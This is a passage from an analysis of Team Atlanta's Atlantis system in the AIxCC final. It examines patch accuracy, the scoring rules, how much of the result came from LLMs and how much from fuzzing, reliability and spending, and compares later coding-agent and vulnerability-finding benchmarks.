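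Atlantis did better in the final, where 31 of its 37 counted patches (83.8 per cent) were correct. The comparison is not quite fair to the single agents, because Atlantis patched only bugs it had found itself, which were probably easier on average. Kim, Min and colleagues count 42 submitted patches rather than 37, which would lower the share to 74 per cent. The other five may have failed the organisers' functional tests, in which case they did not count under the rules.

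Their paper also separates the patches by the kind of bug. For bugs that the organisers had planted, 27 of 28 patches were correct. Only 4 of 14 were correct for other bugs, which included real 0-days and flaws that the organisers had accidentally created while planting something else. The paper attributes the difference to the organisers' functional tests, which were written with the planted bugs in mind and so were less likely to catch a bad patch for another bug. Fourteen patches are a small sample, but bugs in ordinary software are more like this second group.

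One of the four correct patches fixed a real bug in PDFBox, where a loop in a document's page structure caused endless recursion. During the contest, the project's maintainers accepted a patch that was identical except for a blank line. The authors do not know whether that patch came from Atlantis.

### Should a system patch a bug it cannot trigger?

Atlantis submitted a patch only if it had a PoV. Kim and colleagues say they chose this to keep submissions precise, since without a PoV there is no crash to test the patch against. The teams Theori, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse did submit patches without PoVs, but all three limited the number and delayed them. Theori waited at least 45 minutes and considered how well its patches with PoVs were doing.

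Theori's overall accuracy was 44.44 per cent, which gives an accuracy multiplier of

$$1 - (1 - 0.4444)^4 \approx 0.905$$

A multiplier of 0.905 would have taken 21.6 points from Theori's 227 points before the deduction, but Theori lost only 16.3, or about 7 per cent. Atlantis, by contrast, lost slightly more than its overall accuracy implied.

Both differences arise because the organisers applied the multiplier to each challenge separately. Imagine ten challenges worth 14.5 points each, with four accurate submissions in each:

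| Wrong submissions | Points lost if the overall accuracy is used | Points lost if all the errors are in one challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 10.7 |

A few errors hurt a team's score more when they fall in the same challenge than when they are spread across several. The reverse is true of a large number of errors, because the team cannot lose more than a challenge is worth. Zhang and colleagues found that Theori's errors came in bursts on a few challenges.

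Without the lost points, Theori would have finished second and won another $1.5 million in prize money. Patching without PoVs was probably only one of the causes. Theori's PoVs were also often wrong, with an accuracy of 61.8 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it generated many patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly.

The scoring rules favoured a few careful guesses. In a challenge with four accurate submissions worth 14.5 points, one wrong patch lowers the score by 0.02 points, while a correct patch submitted halfway through the task adds 4.5. A single guess therefore raises the expected score if it has a 1 in 200 chance of being right. Four wrong patches lower the score by 0.9 points, so four guesses at one bug are worthwhile if there is at least a 20 per cent chance that one of them is correct. Some bugs are also easy to see in the code but hard to trigger,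 and a system that requires a PoV will never patch those.

By this calculation, Atlantis probably gave up some points by being cautious. It patched a few bugs it had not triggered, but only by luck. In the network tool shadowsocks, for example, the code that reads the word "true" could run past the end of its buffer, and the code for "false" and "null" had the same mistake. Atlantis had a PoV only for "true", but its patch corrected all three.

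Outside a contest, guessed patches are less attractive because someone has to review each wrong one, and without a PoV the reviewer can't quickly check whether the bug exists.

### Bundles and SARIF reports

Atlantis required a PoV to start each patch, which made bundling easy because it already knew which PoV and patch belonged together. Bundles did not lose value over time, and teams could change them until the deadline, so the manager updated its bundles whenever a better match appeared.

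Atlantis submitted 36 bundles, and 35 were correct. Twenty-eight linked a PoV and a patch, seven linked a PoV, a patch and a SARIF report, and one linked a PoV and a SARIF report. Across all seven teams, 8 of 99 bundles were wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that seven of those failed because the patch was bad and one because its parts did not belong together.

Atlantis handles SARIF reports just as cautiously. It first checks whether any harness can reach the reported line. It then compares the report with its own PoVs and patches, and an LLM decides whether they concern the same bug. If they do, Atlantis answers "correct"; otherwise, it waits for new evidence and never answers "incorrect".

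Under this policy, Atlantis could not earn points for the five false reports in the final. It judged 8 of the 13 reports and got 6 right. The other two were false reports that it accepted because it had wrongly matched them to a PoV. In the team's own tests, when the LLM had both a crash and a patch to compare, it had accepted 4 false matches and rejected 230. 42-b3yond-6ug, which let an LLM judge the reports directly, got 10 of the 13 right. The difference was worth less than four points, so the policy hardly affected the result.

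### Can a single agent now do the same work?

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the test on the 63 planted bugs with newer tools. The team ran ten combinations of four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot) and five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all in their February 2026 versions. Each combination received the PoV and the crash log and had up to three attempts per bug. Team members then reviewed the results by hand.

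The best combinations of agent and model correctly patched about 45 of the 63 bugs, and the weakest about 36. Claude Code with the 2025 model had patched 33. The choice of model made more difference than the choice of agent. Even for the best combination, about 20 per cent of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The most common fault was changing what the program did. In a bug modelled on the Log4j flaw of 2021, many agents allowed remote lookups over certain protocols when they should have disabled the lookups entirely.

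For comparison, all seven finalists together patched 43 of the 63 bugs, but they had to find the bugs first, while the coding agents received a PoV for each one. Atlantis had a PoV for 33 of the planted bugs and correctly patched 27 of them, or 82 per cent. The best agent patched 71 per cent, but of a larger and probably harder set. Three of Atlantis's six failures were in systemd, where its patching system did not start. A single coding agent from early 2026 is therefore probably about as good at writing patches as the whole 2025 ensemble, and newer models have since replaced all five in the test.

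Planted bugs may make the agents look better than they are. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* describes a test on real flaws that had just become public, including one in the mail server Exim. The company expected leading models to fix more than 67 per cent of the flaws without leaving any known way to exploit them or breaking anything else, but the actual rate was substantially lower.

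Ensembles still help, but in a different form from the one Atlantis used. In a second experiment, Team Atlanta collected the passing patches from several agents and had an LLM pick the best one, whereas Atlantis would have taken the first. The selected patches were at least as good overall as those of the best single agent, and usually better on bugs where some agents had gone wrong. Using more than three agents did not reliably improve the result. The team has since added the selector and new versions of the agents to OSS-CRS.

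## How much of the win came from language models?

After the final, Team Atlanta wrote that AI alone is not enough and that traditional program analysis remains essential. It compared LLMs to a baby with superpowers, very capable but hard to predict. The team had hoped to use existing analysis tools, but even the leading concolic execution tools needed a lot of work first.

The team also points out that running many methods side by side helps only if the system can reliably tell good answers from bad ones. Atlantis does this with sanitizer crashes and PoV reruns, neither of which needs an LLM.

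### Where the PoVs came from

Kim and colleagues used logs from the final to trace 118 verified PoVs to the parts of Atlantis that produced them. The counts for the six parts of Atlantis-Multilang can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Source | PoVs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Multilang: plain fuzzing | 58 | 49.2% |
| Multilang: supplied seeds | 9 | 7.6% |
| Multilang: Testlang | 8 | 6.8% |
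| Multilang: MLLA | 7 | 5.9% |
| Multilang: concolic execution | 2 | 1.7% |
| Multilang: LLM dictionaries | 0 | 0% |
| Atlantis-C | 18 | 15.3% |
| Atlantis-Java | 15 | 12.7% |
| Unknown | 1 | 0.8% |

Atlantis found almost half of its PoVs by running each harness with the fuzzer it came with. Testlang and MLLA, which rely far more on an LLM, together produced 15, or 13 per cent.

This supports the team's view that traditional methods were essential. It gives less support to the view that those methods needed heavy adaptation, because the most productive tool was the one the team had changed least. Concolic execution, which had taken a lot of work, produced two PoVs. In Java projects, however, Atlantis-Java, with its modified fuzzer and its analysis of sinks, produced 15 of the 23 PoVs listed.

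However, the shares do not measure how much Atlantis would have lost without each part, because the parts of Atlantis-Multilang use a common pool of seeds. In the picture library example, MLLA might write a valid picture with a palette, and the plain fuzzer might then change one byte of it and cause the crash. That PoV would probably appear in the log under plain fuzzing, even if the fuzzer could never have produced a valid palette by itself.

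Speed also affects which component gets credit, because Atlantis keeps only the first PoV for each crash it recognises. On C projects, the log lists 68 duplicates from Atlantis-C and one from Atlantis-Multilang, so Atlantis-C may have found many of the same bugs slightly later. Similarly, an LLM component gets no credit for a bug that the plain fuzzer reached first, so without the plain fuzzer Atlantis might have missed far fewer than half of the bugs.

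The log also counts PoVs, not bugs. Only 43 PoVs scored in the final, far fewer than 118. Patches are a better guide to the number of distinct bugs, since Atlantis tries to write only one patch per bug. Of 41 patches that passed verification, 29 were for PoVs from Atlantis-Multilang, 9 from Atlantis-Java and 2 from Atlantis-C. By this measure, Atlantis-Java contributed much more than Atlantis-C, although it produced fewer PoVs.

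Unstable servers cut some of the logs short, and Kim and colleagues warn that some of the 118 PoVs may have failed the organisers' later review.

### Patching without LLMs

The case that LLMs mattered is much stronger for patching. Automatic repair is older than LLMs, and systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge patched simplified programs. But every AIxCC finalist used LLMs to write its patches.

If Atlantis had found all the same bugs but written no patches, it would have scored under 120 points, enough for fifth place at best. It would have kept its 79.7 points for discovery and 6.0 for SARIF verdicts. It could also have submitted eight bundles linking PoVs to SARIF reports, worth at most 4 points each without a patch.

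The quarter of its LLM money that the team set aside for patching therefore had the clearest effect on the score.

### What fuzzing could find by itself

Zhang and colleagues ran Atlantis-Multilang's plain fuzzer alone to see how many of the planted bugs needed more than fuzzing. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours, ran the test three times and counted a bug as found if any run found it. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted bugs, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java.

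Atlantis found 33 of the planted bugs in the contest, one fewer than its own plain fuzzer found in the lab. The lab test was easier because the researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses they knew could reach a bug. In the contest, the scored projects had 301 harnesses, and each finalist had to divide its machines among them.

The organisers also deliberately made many of the C bugs easy to find. Of the 40 C bugs, 21 were in Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd, and the organisers meant these projects to test patching and handling duplicates more than finding bugs.

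Java programs are harder to fuzz because their inputs often have to follow strict formats such as XML, and because Java projects usually come with worse seeds. Several of the Java bugs also make the program hang or run out of memory, which slows a fuzzer down.

Six of the seven finalists, including Atlantis, each found between 7 and 16 bugs that the fuzzer missed. Atlantis must therefore have missed between 8 and 17 of the bugs that the fuzzer found. Together the finalists found 22 (8 in C and 14 in Java) of the 29 bugs that the fuzzer missed.

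Fifteen of those 22 were in delta tasks, where the code change shows where to look. Others required an input that met strict conditions, such as a valid spreadsheet, or compressed data that triggers the bug only after the program unpacks it. As with the Jenkins back door, an LLM can read such conditions in the source code, while random changes to an input rarely satisfy them.

Zhang and colleagues credit LLMs with most of these extra bugs. Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain added little besides LLM components to ordinary fuzzing, and all three found several bugs that the fuzzer had missed. Directed fuzzing, the main alternative for delta tasks, made no visible difference. Atlantis and 42-b3yond-6ug both used it, but every delta bug they found was also found by a team without it.

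This evidence is indirect because Zhang and colleagues did not run an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component and run the system again to see what it loses. Rebuilding seven large systems on one platform and paying for the LLM calls would have cost too much. Members of Team Atlanta led the research, and a gift from the team helped to fund it. But the fuzzing result does not seem to come from bias in Atlantis's favour, since it suggests that over half of the planted bugs did not need an elaborate system.

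### What the other finalists show

The finalists relied on LLMs to very different degrees, which allows a rough comparison. The discovery scores below are after the accuracy multiplier.

| Team | Discovery in C | Discovery in Java | Spending on LLMs | Spending on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 52.6 | 27.0 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Trail of Bits | 31.0 | 21.3 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
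| Theori | 22.7 | 31.6 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 22.6 | 29.7 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Shellphish | 31.4 | 16.5 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 49.1 | 21.1 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 0.0 | $700 | $7,100 |

In C, 42-b3yond-6ug came within four points of Atlantis while spending $1,100 on LLMs. Its system was built around fuzzing and used models only for secondary tasks such as generating seeds. In Java, the top two teams were Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, an interview-based comparison published just before the results, describes them as the teams that used LLMs as their main reasoning engine.

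This fits the laboratory result that fuzzing was enough for most of the C bugs and that LLMs mattered more in Java. Atlantis was strong in both languages, although a failure on one Java project, described below, lowered its Java score.

The teams' spending on LLMs also follows the final ranking, except for Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. This is weak evidence that LLM use decided the result, because LLM costs add up for as long as a system keeps running.

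### Reliability

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. They estimate that a system that reliably ran plain fuzzing and a simple LLM patching agent could have finished in the top three.

The Wireshark project caused the most trouble. One task had 47 harnesses of about 20.9 gigabytes each, so the compiled files took up about a terabyte. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive until their scores levelled off after the third and fourth of the contest's seven phases. The researchers suspect that the task filled the systems' disks, though the surviving logs are too incomplete to prove it. Lacrosse's system stopped working after its main scheduling machine ran out of memory.

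Atlantis scored in all seven phases and built most of its lead from the third phase on. But it did no useful work on the tasks from Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, even though it kept sending signals that it was running. POI contained 7 of the 63 planted bugs.

Atlantis also nearly entered the final with a serious mistake in its patching code. To avoid changing harnesses, the code skipped any source file with "fuzz" in its path. In the last integration test, hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the name of every project. Atlantis would have skipped every source file and patched nothing. The team fixed the code in time, and later found that no project in the final had such a name, so the mistake would have done no harm.

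Reliability therefore explains much of Atlantis's lead over rivals that also used LLMs. Atlantis still needed LLMs to win, because without them to write patches it would have finished far behind, even if it had been perfectly stable.

### Money

Team Atlanta spent $103,300 in the final, or about $263 per point. Trail of Bits spent $39,600, or about $181 per point. Theori spent the least per point, about $151.

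Most of the difference in spending between the top two teams was in computing. Atlantis spent four times as much on it as Trail of Bits, but only 1.4 times as much on LLMs. Part of the computing gap is probably because Trail of Bits' system stalled and did less work. Spending heavily on computing was not enough to win, either. The teams All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish each spent more than $50,000 on it and scored less than half as much as Atlantis.

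Kim and colleagues suggest that Atlantis may also have gained from using more powerful models than Trail of Bits did. But Team Atlanta wrote in its blog post that small models such as GPT-4o-mini often did better than larger ones on its tasks, which makes this explanation less convincing.

### Have stronger models changed the balance?

The models in Atlantis date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at finding bugs by reading code. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compares four ways of using LLMs to find logic bugs, where a program breaks one of its own rules, often without crashing, and reports that the simplest methods worked best.

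*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, most of them in SQLite and the image library image-png. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 when it reviewed the source code as an agent, and 8 when it tried to prove informally that the code was correct. LLM-assisted fuzzing and LLM-directed symbolic execution, a relative of concolic execution, found none.

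When the researchers also gave the model the rule the code was supposed to follow, informal proofs found all 21 bugs and code review found 20, while fuzzing found one. In the symbolic execution test, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two.

The number of bugs found depended heavily on the model. When reviewing code without a hint about the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

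These results are weak evidence of how Atlantis would do with a new model, because the AIxCC bugs had to cause a failure that a fuzzer could detect, and logic bugs often don't. But the test shows that a good model can find bugs that a system like Atlantis would probably never detect.

CyberGym, a benchmark for reproducing known vulnerabilities, points the other way. A system receives a description of a vulnerability and the source code, and has to write a PoV. The best systems managed about 20 per cent when the benchmark came out. *CyberGym Benchmark*, an online summary of published results, gives these scores from May 2026:

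- Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 66.6 per cent.
- Claude Mythos Preview alone scored 83.1 per cent.
- MDASH, a Microsoft system that combines several models and specialised agents, scored 88.45 per cent.

By August a system from the security company TrendAI had reached 97 per cent, according to TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym*. Although it ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, it scored over 12 points more than two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. The system tries cheap conventional methods before it calls an LLM. TrendAI argues that the leading systems all use the same few models and differ only in the engineering around them.

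The gap between Opus 4.6 alone and TrendAI's system is about 30 points, but engineering may not account for all of it. TrendAI's system uses other models and a store of exploit patterns from earlier work, and the two tests may have had different settings. TrendAI also has a commercial interest in the result. CyberGym specifies the bug to reproduce, so it doesn't test the search for unknown bugs, which used most of Atlantis's machines.

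Stronger models can also make demanding traditional methods more practical. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

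A recent case from ordinary software also combined a language model with conventional tools. The developer pancake maintains radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs that has over a million lines of code. He had fuzzed it for years and had already fixed the bugs that an OpenAI system found. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes 372 more vulnerability reports from Anthropic's scanner, which uses its Mythos model. Each report included a way to reproduce the crash, and he spotted no false positives. He gives much of the credit to the software around the model, which builds radare2 with a sanitizer, runs it and checks each finding. The model found bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, but a sanitizer was still needed to confirm they were real, as in Atlantis.
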